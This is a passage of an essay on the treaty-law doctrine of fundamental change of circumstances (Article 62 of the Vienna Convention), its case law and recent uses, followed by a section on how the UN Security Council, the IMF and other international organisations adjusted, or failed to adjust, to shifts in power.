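Governments that could not get a treaty revised have sometimes argued that the law had already released them from it. Russia did so over the Black Sea in 1870, and China over a sixty-year-old treaty with Belgium in 1926. The argument conflicts with the basic rule of treaty law, *pacta sunt servanda* (Latin for "agreements must be kept"), under which a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified the exception to this rule, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), as "fundamental change of circumstances". States still invoke it, but the International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty on this ground. A change in the balance of power alone would almost certainly not qualify.

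### From an unwritten term to vital interests

*Termination of Maritime Boundaries Due to a Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Árnadóttir, 2016) traces the idea in international law to Alberico Gentili, a sixteenth-century jurist who borrowed it from writers on civil law. Most later writers treated it as an unwritten term in every treaty without an end date. They presumed the parties had agreed on the understanding that conditions would stay roughly the same, so the treaty lapsed when conditions changed. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wanted a much narrower exception. In a passage quoted in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?* (Kulaga, 2019), he let a state out of a contract only if carrying it out would ruin the state.

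In the late nineteenth century, German-speaking jurists built a general theory on a similar idea. Georg Jellinek argued in 1880 that a state could abandon a treaty when its self-preservation was in danger, and Erich Kaufmann developed the theory in his 1911 dissertation. On this view, states have a fundamental right to exist and develop, and a treaty stops binding a state that would have to sacrifice these vital interests to perform it.

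This test was strict in principle, and the English jurist James Brierly thought that changes large enough to threaten a state's existence were too rare to matter. But each state judged for itself whether its vital interests were in danger, so a government could use the theory to escape almost any treaty it disliked. In 1933 Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the International Court, examined the few occasions on which states had broken treaties in the doctrine's name. He concluded that self-preservation had obviously not been at stake, unless the term covered every change in "the constellation of power" that let a state ignore a burdensome promise with impunity. Russia's conduct in 1870 fits his description, since the Black Sea clauses had never threatened its existence.

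### Why the Commission feared abuse

After 1945 the United Nations asked the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, to codify treaty law. Sir Humphrey Waldock wrote its first full draft of the article. In *Second report on the law of treaties*, Waldock (1963) rejected the unwritten term as a fiction. He argued that in most cases the parties had never thought about a change of circumstances, and that if they had, they would probably have dealt with it differently. A test based on imagined intentions also encouraged each state to claim whatever intentions suited it. He proposed an objective rule, founded on "equity and justice", that would apply whatever the parties had intended. A change would entitle a party to call for the treaty's termination but would not end it automatically.

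The Commission worried mainly that, because no court had general authority over states, a government that announced a change of circumstances would usually be the judge of its own claim. Waldock quoted a warning from his predecessor, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, that circumstances in international life are always changing, so it is "all too easy" to find a change to complain about. Fitzmaurice had written that such changes rarely make a treaty impossible to perform or rob it of its purpose, and mostly affect whether a government still wants to perform it. The Brazilian member, Gilberto Amado, recalled that his generation had learned to distrust the doctrine as a "serpent of the law".

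Waldock kept the doctrine, though leaving it out would have been simpler, because a treaty can last for generations and become a very heavy burden on one party. If the other party refuses any change and there is no legal remedy, the burdened state may eventually break the treaty. He expected few such cases, since most modern treaties were short-term or let a party leave after giving notice. He saw the rule mainly as a "lever to induce a spirit of compromise" and also called it a safety valve. The United States used the same phrase in 1967 but thought the doctrine's dangers outweighed the advantage of having a safety valve.

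Fitzmaurice wanted to confine the doctrine to treaties without a fixed term, since a state could wait for a fixed-term treaty to expire. Waldock disagreed, pointing out how much had changed within ten or twenty years during the twentieth century. His view prevailed, and Article 62 covers both kinds of treaty. When the Vienna conference voted on the article in May 1969, only 12 of 105 delegations declined to support it. Árnadóttir attributes most of this resistance to the exception for boundaries.

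### The conditions in Article 62

Article 62 has a negative form, under which a party may *not* invoke a change of circumstances unless it meets certain conditions. At the conference, Venezuela proposed a positive wording and withdrew it after Britain, France, India, the Soviet Union and others objected. The Commission's own commentary counts five conditions:

1. The change concerns circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty.
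2. The change is fundamental.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
4. The existence of those circumstances was an essential basis of the parties' consent.
5. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

The Dutch delegate complained that nobody could be certain what words such as "fundamental", "essential" and "radically" meant. Waldock replied that the Commission had tried many combinations of words, and he invited the conference to find stricter ones, but nobody did. Schwelb thinks the vagueness was tolerable in itself, since every legal system uses broad terms such as "the reasonable man". He was more concerned with whether an impartial body would apply the words.

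The requirement that the parties had not foreseen the change caused the most trouble in drafting. An earlier version excluded only changes that the parties had both foreseen and provided for in the treaty. Mustafa Kamil Yasseen of Iraq and Milan Bartoš of Yugoslavia opposed even this, because they considered the doctrine a rule that no treaty could override. Bartoš feared that strong states would otherwise make weak ones sign away their right to invoke it, and he noted that World Bank agreements already contained clauses of this kind. Waldock and the French member, André Gros, saw no reason why parties should not make their own arrangements, and most of the Commission agreed. Under the final text, a clause about a particular change tends to rule out Article 62 because it proves that the parties foresaw the change, while a clause about change in general is weaker evidence of foresight.

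Because the condition about consent refers to the "parties", the circumstances must have been an essential basis of consent on both sides, and one government's private reason for signing is not enough. Kulaga points out that this is hard to combine with the requirement that the change was unforeseen. A state has to show that everyone clearly relied on a certain fact and that nobody had expected it to change.

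The last condition is that the change must transform obligations still to be performed. If a state has already handed over a province or paid a debt, no obligation remains to be transformed. Nor does a treaty meet the condition merely by becoming expensive or unpopular. The Italian delegate considered this requirement the new element in the article, because the older doctrine had been concerned mainly with the circumstances and much less with how the obligations had changed.

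### Exceptions and procedure

Even a change that meets all five conditions cannot end a treaty that establishes a boundary. The Commission feared that without this exception, the rule would become a source of "dangerous frictions". Afghanistan, Bolivia, Ecuador and Morocco, which all had grievances about their borders, argued for removing the exception. Kenya admitted that colonial powers had drawn many boundaries arbitrarily but supported the exception. The United States wanted to widen it to cover any treaty that settled the status of territory, but lost by 43 votes to 14. The exception excludes from the article the subject on which rising powers had most often demanded revision.

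A party also cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty, or of any other obligation it owed to the other parties. Waldock had wanted to exclude every change that the claimant had caused or substantially contributed to. Bartoš objected, giving the example of a farming country that industrialises and no longer wants its earlier trade treaties. The Commission dropped this wider exclusion, so a state that has transformed itself by lawful means may still invoke the article if it meets the conditions.

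Under Articles 65 to 68, a state invoking the doctrine must notify the other parties in writing of its claim, its reasons and the measure it proposes, and must normally wait at least three months. If nobody objects, it can carry out the measure by sending them a formal document. If another party objects, both sides must seek a peaceful settlement, for example by negotiation or arbitration. After twelve months without a solution, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation before a panel of experts, whose report is not binding. The state can withdraw its notice at any time before it takes effect. Denmark had wanted to deny the doctrine to any state unwilling to put the dispute before a tribunal, but the conference did not adopt that condition.

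The Convention came into force in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties. Several important states, including the United States and India, have never become parties. But courts regard Article 62 as largely a statement of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states in general, so its conditions apply to many states and treaties that the Convention does not cover.

### The doctrine in court

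The 1932 *Free Zones* case concerned treaties of 1815 and 1816, part of the settlement after Napoleon. They had kept French and Sardinian customs posts back from the border around Geneva so that the city could trade freely with the countryside it depended on. In 1923 France moved its customs posts up to the border. It argued that Geneva had levied no customs duties in 1815, and that the introduction of Swiss federal duties in 1849 had removed the reason for the zones. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court, found no proof that the parties had created the zones because Geneva levied no duties. It also noted how long France had waited to complain. The Court ordered France to move its customs posts back and declined to rule on whether the doctrine existed. Waldock observed that even France had argued that a change of circumstances could end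 a treaty only if the other party agreed or a court confirmed it.

The *Fisheries Jurisdiction* case of 1973 concerned a 1961 agreement between Britain and Iceland that the International Court could hear any dispute over a further extension of Iceland's fishing zone. When Iceland announced that it would extend the zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles, Britain sued. Iceland refused to appear but wrote to the Court that its vital interests were involved and that modern fishing methods had changed the situation. The Court accepted that Article 62 reflected customary law in many respects, and added that, on the traditional view, a fundamental change was one that endangered a state's existence or vital development. But it held that changes in fishing methods had not transformed the duty to submit disputes to the Court, and that this was exactly the kind of dispute the agreement covered. In 1974 the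 Court ruled that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British boats. Iceland ignored the ruling, and in 1976, after clashes at sea and an Icelandic threat to close a NATO base, Britain accepted a zone of 200 miles.

The leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which the Court decided in 1997. In 1977 communist Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube as a joint investment. Hungary stopped work in 1989 amid environmental protests, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. Its reasons included the end of communism and the planned economy, the project's shrinking profits, and new environmental knowledge and law.

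The Court rejected all of these arguments. It agreed that the political conditions of 1977 were relevant, but said the treaty's purpose was to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation. Communist rule was not so closely linked to these aims that it formed an essential basis of consent, and its end had not radically changed what each side had to do. The Court treated the economic system in the same way. The project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform the obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty's clauses allowed the parties to take it into account. By eleven votes to four, the judges held that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. They also found that Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place, had no right to operate the river diversion its predecessor had built.

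A claim succeeded the following year in *Racke*, before the European Court of Justice. The European Community had granted Yugoslavia lower tariffs in a cooperation agreement, and in November 1991 it suspended them because of the civil war. Racke, a German wine importer, had to pay the full duty on wine from Kosovo and challenged the suspension. The Court held that peace in Yugoslavia, and institutions able to carry out the agreement throughout the country, had been an essential condition of the cooperation. It did not require performance to have become impossible, and saw no point in granting preferences to stimulate trade with a country that was breaking up. The judges asked only whether the Community had made a manifest error in applying the rule, a much easier test than Hungary had faced. They also held that the detailed procedure in Article 65 was not customary law, although the International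 Court had said in 1997 that Articles 65 to 67 generally reflected customary law.

*Rebus Redux* (Munnelly, 1989) describes the Dutch suspension of aid to Suriname, a dispute that never reached a court. When Suriname became independent of the Netherlands in 1975, the Dutch promised it 3.5 billion guilders over ten to fifteen years. Army officers seized power in 1980, and in December 1982 they arrested sixteen leading opponents and shot fifteen of them. Two days later the Netherlands suspended the aid, arguing in a diplomatic note that conditions in Suriname had changed fundamentally and unforeseeably. Suriname's military rulers replied that the aid treaty concerned economic and social development, which had not fundamentally changed. In 1989 the suspension was still in place, and the Dutch had paid no compensation.

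Munnelly regards this as a model case for the doctrine. The Surinamese reply looks stronger now than it did at the time, because in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* the Court asked how closely the changed circumstance was linked to the treaty's purpose. But the Dutch parliament, largely out of concern for human rights, had refused to vote for independence until it had assurances of a constitution. That is fairly good evidence of what the Dutch were relying on, and the Surinamese leaders who gave the assurances must have known it.

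### Whether a power shift can qualify

Waldock's first draft would have excluded any change in the policy or motives of the state that wanted to leave the treaty. Roberto Ago of Italy supported the idea, arguing that treaties would be useless if a new policy were enough to end them. Yasseen countered with the example of a country whose new government had come to power to keep it out of all alliances, and asked whether an old treaty of alliance could still bind it. The Commission left the exclusion out but explained in its commentary that the definition should be enough to stop abuse. The commentary also covers general changes outside the treaty, which would include a shift in the balance of power. Such a change counts only if it alters a circumstance that was an essential basis of consent.

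States have occasionally relied on broad political change of this kind. When President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966, he cited changes in Europe and Asia since 1949 and the development of France's "own forces", which had recently acquired nuclear weapons. France then ended five military agreements with the United States. Albania left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in 1968 after other members invaded Czechoslovakia. Both cases concerned military alliances. An unwilling ally is of little use, so the other parties had little reason to hold it to its obligations.

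The collapse of an entire order has been treated as a fundamental change of circumstances at least once, though not by a court. In the peace settlement after 1918, several states promised to protect minorities, and the League of Nations guaranteed those promises. According to Waldock, a later UN study found that the changes in the particular countries did not justify applying the doctrine, but that circumstances as a whole had changed so much between 1939 and 1947 that the promises should be considered to have ended. This is weaker support for a power-shift argument than it seems, because the League, which was supposed to enforce the promises, had ceased to exist.

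Suppose a defeated state agrees to keep no more than 100,000 soldiers and is much stronger thirty years later. The balance of power existed when it signed, and the change may well be fundamental, but the claim then runs into difficulty:

- Governments know that relative strength changes, so they can rarely call a shift unforeseen, although its speed or cause may surprise them.
- The defeated state may have signed only because it was weak, but its partners would deny that its weakness was an essential basis of *their* consent. They might say that they wanted the limit precisely because it could recover.
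- The obligation is the same as on the first day. A limit of 100,000 men may be more humiliating for a strong country, but it requires nothing new.

The 1997 judgment supports this reading. The end of communism and the break-up of the Soviet bloc changed European politics far more than most power shifts do, but the Court still held that they had not removed the basis of a treaty about dams.

A state that has become more vulnerable has a better argument for invoking the doctrine than one that has become more powerful. If a country outside a disarmament treaty rearms, or a new weapon appears, an unchanged limit may leave a party open to attack. Russia made this kind of argument in 1870 when it complained that ironclads had made its restrictions more unequal. The claim would be strongest if the treaty rested on a ratio of military strength, as the Washington naval treaty did. But Article XXI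 of that treaty let a party call a conference when its security had changed, and Waldock cited it as an example of a clause that serves the same purpose as the doctrine. Parties with such a clause, or with a right to leave on notice, seldom need to invoke Article 62.

There is a good reason not to count power shifts as a fundamental change of circumstances. If growing stronger released a state from its promises, treaties would stop binding states just when those states became able to break them, and nobody could rely on a rising power's promises. But under this strict reading, a rising power has no legal remedy when its partners refuse to negotiate, and Waldock had wanted the rule precisely so that a dissatisfied state would not have to choose between obeying a treaty and breaking it. The strict reading is probably right on balance, but it leaves treaty revision to politics.

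### Vital interests since 2001

Kulaga argues that governments are returning to the older idea that vital interests can override a treaty. One of his examples is Geoffrey Cox, the British attorney general, who told the House of Commons during the Brexit debate in March 2019 that a state may withdraw from a treaty that is "no longer compatible with its fundamental interests". Cox was discussing a protocol on Northern Ireland that Parliament then rejected, so nobody tested the theory.

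Denmark passed a law in 2017 that would let it turn asylum seekers away at the border in a crisis, despite its agreement with the European Union on handling their claims. The minister responsible argued that international law frees a state from a treaty when unforeseen changes make the treaty a serious threat to the state's existence or welfare.

Russia made the argument that comes closest to invoking the balance of power. In 2016 it suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of weapons-grade plutonium, citing American sanctions, the expansion of NATO's military infrastructure and the growing number of American troops near Russia's borders. The United States disputed Russia's account of the facts and said that both countries still had an interest in the agreement. Russia denounced it in October 2025.

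The evidence for a revival is rather thin. In several of Kulaga's cases, the doctrine was used to support a step that the state could take without it or never took. Ecuador's constitutional court called the country's new constitution a fundamental change, but the president used the withdrawal clause to end the investment treaty in question in 2017. The Kenyan parliament voted in 2013 to leave the International Criminal Court, but Kenya is still a member. Poland relied on Article 62 in 2001 to end seven old treaties on cultural and scientific cooperation. The other states accepted this or stayed silent, except Cuba, which thought its treaty had ended for other reasons. Since no state wanted to keep these treaties, the case shows little about disputed ones.

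### The Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investment in energy, including coal, oil and gas, and lets investors take governments to arbitration. A party can leave on one year's notice, but existing investments keep their protection for another twenty years. Some lawyers argued that climate change, or the international response to it, was a fundamental change of circumstances that would free departing states from this twenty-year obligation. Opponents answered that governments had known about global warming in 1994. They had signed the UN climate convention two years earlier, and the energy treaty's preamble mentions that convention.

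Governments chose the safer route of using the treaty's withdrawal clause. Italy had already left this way in 2016, France, Germany and Poland followed in 2023, and Britain and the European Union left in 2025. Many of the remaining parties supported a modernised version, which their conference adopted in December 2024. Most EU states have also agreed among themselves that investors from one member state cannot use the treaty to sue another, which reduces the effect of the twenty-year rule within Europe. Investors from elsewhere can still rely on the rule.

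### The Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 has no withdrawal clause and remains in force until India and Pakistan replace it with another treaty. It assigned three eastern rivers to India and three western ones to Pakistan, though India may build certain kinds of hydroelectric plant on the western rivers. India formally asked Pakistan to renegotiate in January 2023 and again in August 2024. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, told DW that India's reasons included climate change, new dam-building technology and worse relations between the two countries.

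In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and placed the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Treaty law has no category of abeyance, so lawyers had to fit the measure into an existing one. Völkerrechtsblog's *India, the Indus Waters Treaty and the Limits of Good Faith* sets out the case for India, presenting fundamental change of circumstances as a possible basis and stressing that Pakistan had reportedly not answered requests for talks. The International Water Law Project (2025) points out that India is not a party to the Vienna Convention but that the customary rules on suspending treaties still bind it.

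Pakistan had already started an arbitration over the design of Indian hydroelectric plants, and it asked the arbitrators to rule on the treaty's status too. India took no part. *Pakistan Wins Indus Waters Battle at The Hague* (Hussain, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the five arbitrators unanimously held that the treaty "remains fully in force". They examined and rejected every reason India had given in public, including sovereignty, terrorism, population growth, climate change and the need for clean energy. *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026) adds that they explicitly rejected the argument of fundamental change of circumstances and reaffirmed *pacta sunt servanda*.

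The population argument was always weak, because India's population growth was foreseeable in 1960. Climate change was more plausibly unforeseen, but a drier river basin arguably makes a water-sharing rule more necessary.

The award has not changed Indian policy. According to News On AIR's *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty* (2026), the foreign ministry replied that India had never recognised the panel and that the treaty remained in abeyance. Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reported that India's terms were still the same in October. India is upstream and much stronger, so Pakistan has few ways to enforce the ruling.

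### The landmine ban

The most recent cases concern the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined it and has used such mines extensively in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. The withdrawal clause allows a state to leave six months after giving notice, without having to prove that circumstances have changed. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026.

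Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under that clause a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that the Ukrainian law cites Article 62. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry's argument that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty* reports President Zelensky's statement that mines and other weapons would help Ukraine reach "at least parity in forces".

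This is about as close as a modern government has come to invoking the balance of power under Article 62, and the legal response was hostile. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict at all. That goes rather far, since Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves the effects of war on treaties open, and the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on that subject preserve fundamental change of circumstances as a possible ground. The clinic's other main argument is stronger. The parties promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and the withdrawal clause deals expressly with states at war, so they clearly had war in mind and can hardly call it unforeseen.

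Norway, Austria, Belgium, Switzerland and other states sent the United Nations formal objections to Ukraine's suspension of the convention. *States Parties Affirm*, by Norwegian People's Aid, reports that the parties to the convention rejected the suspension at their annual meeting in December 2025. Ukraine's military case was at least as strong as that of its five neighbours, since Russia had invaded it. The neighbours left lawfully because they were at peace and could use the withdrawal clause.

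## Institutions after 1945 that adjusted to new powers, and those that did not

Historians of war mostly study orders that collapsed, which can make power shifts look more destructive than they are. Scholars of international organisations tend to make the opposite mistake, focusing on organisations that survived. According to *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), they have written at length about why NATO outlived the Cold War but have rarely compared it with alliances that did not last.

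The decades since 1945 help correct the first bias, because power shifted a great deal while the main institutions survived. West Germany and Japan recovered from defeat, the European empires broke up, the Soviet Union dissolved and China became the world's second-largest economy. The UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) survived all of these changes. The Council has never reconsidered who deserves a permanent seat, while the Fund has repeatedly but slowly adjusted its members' shares.

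### The Security Council: five fixed seats

In 1945 the UN Charter gave the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China permanent seats on the Security Council. The Council also had six elected members. Each permanent member can veto any decision that is not procedural. Under Article 108, amending the Charter requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones, so a permanent member can lose its privileges only if it agrees to.

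UN members have amended the Charter once to change the size of the Security Council. By 1963 decolonisation had helped to raise UN membership from 51 to more than 110, and the new members wanted more of the elected seats. That December the General Assembly voted to increase the number of elected seats from six to ten. Of the permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment, which took effect in August 1965. They probably did not want to offend the new states of Africa and Asia, and the reform did not affect the permanent members' vetoes.

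The next change concerned who represented China. The Nationalist government had lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, but it kept China's seat for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971 the Assembly voted 76 to 35 to seat the People's Republic and expel the Nationalist delegates. The United States opposed the expulsion, although President Nixon had already announced that he would visit Beijing. Because the Assembly treated this as a question of representation, it did not have to amend the Charter, and no permanent member could use its veto.

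Russia took over the Soviet seat even more easily. On 24 December 1991 its president, Boris Yeltsin, informed the UN Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, with the support of other former Soviet republics. Nobody objected, and the UN held no vote. Russia kept the veto even though it had only about half the Soviet population and its economy was shrinking fast.

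No country has ever gained or lost a permanent seat on the UN Security Council because it grew stronger or weaker, and the UN has no working procedure for reallocating these seats. Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), notes that Japan has ranked above Britain and France on the composite index of national capability since roughly the 1970s. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2 per cent and Russia 1.6. The General Assembly does adjust these contributions every three years, mainly according to national income, and China's share for 2025–27 is 20 per cent.

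Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaigned together for permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 2005. China opposed Japan, the United States opposed the plan, and each candidate had rivals in its own region, such as Pakistan for India and Italy for Germany. African governments wanted two permanent seats with vetoes and would not accept less. None of the competing proposals came to a vote. Governments have negotiated formally since 2009, and in the 2024 Pact for the Future they promised to reform the Council and give priority to Africa's claims. The Council still has fifteen seats. This is only partly because the permanent members can veto amendments. The reformers have also never assembled the two-thirds majority that forced those members to decide on enlargement in the 1960s.

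The fixed seats have helped keep the major powers in the UN, because each permanent member of the Security Council would lose its veto by leaving. None has ever left, whereas the League lost Japan, Germany and Italy. The drawback is that the Council cannot act against any of the five, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed in 2022.

### IMF quotas

A member's IMF quota determines its subscription, most of its votes and how much it can normally borrow. All members receive the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5 per cent of the total. Each member also gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota. The Fund must review quotas at least every five years, and GDP has half the weight in the formula that guides the negotiations. A change in quotas needs 85 per cent of all votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent,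 can block it.

A member's quota also cannot change without that member's consent. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that the founders of the main post-war organisations included legal safeguards to balance the interests of strong and weak states. The consent rule protects small members in this way, but also declining ones.

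After the financial crisis of 2008, the IMF needed more money to lend, and the large emerging economies had it. In 2009 China agreed to buy up to $50 billion in IMF notes. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and move about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and underrepresented economies. China's share would rise from 4.0 to 6.4 per cent, making it the third-largest member. The reform depended on the US Congress, which did not approve it until December 2015. It took effect on 26 January 2016, and the United States kept enough votes to block major decisions.

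The next two reviews did not change the members' shares. The first ended in 2020 without any increase, and in the second, the governors agreed in December 2023 to raise every quota by 50 per cent. The table compares the quota shares since 2016 with shares of world output in 2024, at market exchange rates.

| Country | Share of quotas (%) | Share of world output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 26 |
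| Japan | 6.5 | 4 |
| China | 6.4 | 17 |
| Germany | 5.6 | 4 |
| Britain | 4.2 | 3 |
| France | 4.2 | 3 |

China's quota in the International Monetary Fund is slightly smaller than Japan's, though Japan's economy is less than a quarter the size of China's. China produced about 9 per cent of world output in 2010, so its quota is smaller relative to its economy now than it was before the reform. The periodic reviews have let the Fund adjust, but much more slowly than China has grown. The United States also has a quota share below its share of world output, so any large increase for China would have to come mainly from Japan, Europe and smaller members.

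### Why some institutions adjust faster

Lipscy compares international institutions to firms, whose behavior depends on how much competition they face. His explanation rests on outside options, meaning what a member could get by leaving. If a dissatisfied member can get much the same service elsewhere, its threat to leave is credible and the others have reason to accommodate it. Without a good substitute, the threat is not credible and the original terms can last for decades.

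The IMF and the World Bank make a good comparison because they came out of the same 1944 conference, have similar members and weight votes by financial contribution. Many governments and private bodies can give development aid, so the World Bank has plenty of competition. Lending in a financial crisis, as the IMF does, favours one global institution because the lender needs to know about banks all over the world, raise very large sums quickly and impose conditions that no single government wants to answer for.

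From the early 1980s, Japan demanded more influence in the World Bank and the IMF and threatened to withhold money. It got what it wanted much faster in the World Bank. Lipscy finds that for more than half a century, Germany, Italy and Japan had fewer IMF votes relative to the size of their economies than the wartime Allies did. Japan's share of the votes looks generous today mainly because its share of the world economy has since shrunk.

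China's experience fits less well. It has more outside options in development lending than Japan ever had, but its share of votes in the World Bank, about 6 per cent, is no better than its share in the Fund. China may have preferred to use those options rather than bargain with them for more votes. In January 2016 it opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with 57 founding members, including Britain, Germany and France, despite American objections. A rising power with good alternatives may therefore build a new institution, which relieves some of the pressure to reform the old one.

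The Security Council also fits Lipscy's theory, since no other body can authorise force with the same legal effect. But its amendment rule alone would predict the same result, so the case adds little support for the theory. Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organisation, went furthest in adjusting to changes in power. In its later years, it used a rule that updated votes as members' weight changed, without a new negotiation each time.

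Kruck and Zangl (2020), in *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts*, point out that besides threatening to leave, challengers use arguments about fairness, offers of something in return, and appeals to shared principles to win a larger role. Brazil shamed the United States over patents on essential medicines in 2001. In 2008 India agreed to international inspections of its civilian nuclear plants and gained acceptance, in practice, as a nuclear power.

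In work with colleagues on the IMF and the World Trade Organization (WTO), they argue that institutions can adapt to rising powers but seldom do so easily or completely. Success depends on whether the rising states can undermine the institution and challenge its legitimacy. The WTO decides by consensus, so a large trading state can do great damage by withholding its agreement. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada dominated trade negotiations. After Brazil, India and others resisted their proposals at a conference in Cancún in 2003, Brazil and India joined the inner circle without any change in the formal rules. The wider circle also meant that more governments could stop a deal, and the main talks broke down in 2008, partly over a dispute between India and the United States about farm imports.

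### How often organisations end

A few prominent cases cannot show how often institutions survive a power shift, so Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006. Each had a charter, at least three member states and a permanent administration. About two in five (216) had ceased to exist by 2016. Nearly half of these had merged with another organisation or handed over to a successor, so cooperation often continued under a new name.

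To test the effect of power shifts, she used an existing measure of yearly changes in the major states' relative strength, based on the composite index. The last column below gives the percentage of existing organisations that ended in each decade.

| Period | Conditions | Ended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1913 | Stable | 3 |
| 1914–1923 | Volatile balance of power | 35 |
| 1924–1928 | Stable | 0 |
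| 1929–1938 | Economic depression | 22 |
| 1939–1949 | Volatile balance of power | 27 |
| 1950–1955 | Stable | 19 |
| 1956–1967 | Rapid decolonisation | 19 |
| 1968–1978 | Stable | 8 |
| 1979–1988 | Stable | 6 |
| 1989–1998 | Volatile balance of power | 18 |
| 1999–2016 | Stable | 6 |

Organisations clearly ended more often in volatile periods. But two of the three volatile periods included world wars, which, besides shifting power, stop meetings, cut off money and turn members into enemies. The third, after the Cold War, had no war between great powers, and organisations ended at a slightly lower rate than in the stable early 1950s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni acknowledges that it is hard to tell from such figures whether organisations ended because power had shifted or because their members no longer found them useful. The measure also detects sudden changes better than steady ones. Under it,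 1999–2016 counts as stable, though China's economy grew enormously in those years, and few organisations ended during them.

An organisation's age, size and function also mattered. Between 1939 and 1949, 55 per cent of organisations less than ten years old ended, twice the overall rate. Small organisations were more likely to end than large ones. Over the two centuries, security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those setting standards for the post or for weights and measures. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) reports that major organisations are much less likely to end than minor ones, though 21 have ended since 1815.

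Her case studies show how power can decide whether an institution survives. Separate commissions kept the Danube and the Rhine open to shipping, and Nazi Germany stopped cooperating with both in 1936. After the war, the Soviet Union controlled most of the states along the Danube and replaced the old arrangement with one under its own leadership. The Rhine stayed under Western control, and its commission still exists.

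The Bank for International Settlements began in 1930 to handle German reparations, which ended two years later. In 1944 the United States and its allies called for the bank's abolition. It survived because European central bankers found other uses for it and because it earned its own income.

### Who withdraws, and whether it matters

Most organisations that lose a member carry on. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, examined 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014, of which 136 ended without a successor. After allowing for region, purpose, size and the world wars, they found that neither a withdrawal in itself nor the number of states leaving made much difference to whether an organisation survived.

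Researchers estimate that the departure of a founding member multiplies the risk that an organisation will end in the following year by about five, although the margin of error runs from about 1.4 to 20. They warn that the departure may be a symptom instead of a cause. For example, founding states left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

They also report that organisations lasted longer after an economically powerful member left, apparently because some reformed and others found it easier to agree. This result needs caution because the coefficient is so extreme that there were probably no cases of an organisation ending the year after such an exit. Power is also measured within each organisation, so a middling economy can count as powerful in a small one. Of the 51 organisations that a powerful member left, 44 survived and five eventually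 ended.

In a later policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no upward trend. States were more likely to leave when their policies had moved away from those of other members and when their relative power was declining. Nationalist or populist governments were not consistently more likely to leave. About half of the departing states later came back.

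Declining states may leave international institutions to force a change while they still have influence, because their bargaining position will only get worse. German leaders reasoned in a similar way about war in 1914. A rising state has reason to wait for better terms, but Japan and Germany left the League of Nations in the 1930s while their power was growing. A 2024 article names diverging policies and the example of other departing states as the main causes of withdrawal, which suggests that decline is a secondary one.

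Power shifts therefore predict both outcomes to some extent, but neither result is much evidence about security orders among great powers. The Concert of Europe had no secretariat and does not count as an organisation in these data. The League counts as one case, with the same weight as a commodity council, and the UN has not ended. The League also survived for years in name only, so a record of when organisations end misses much of their decline. Too few great-power orders have existed to separate the effects of power, war and ideology statistically.

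### The leading power leaves

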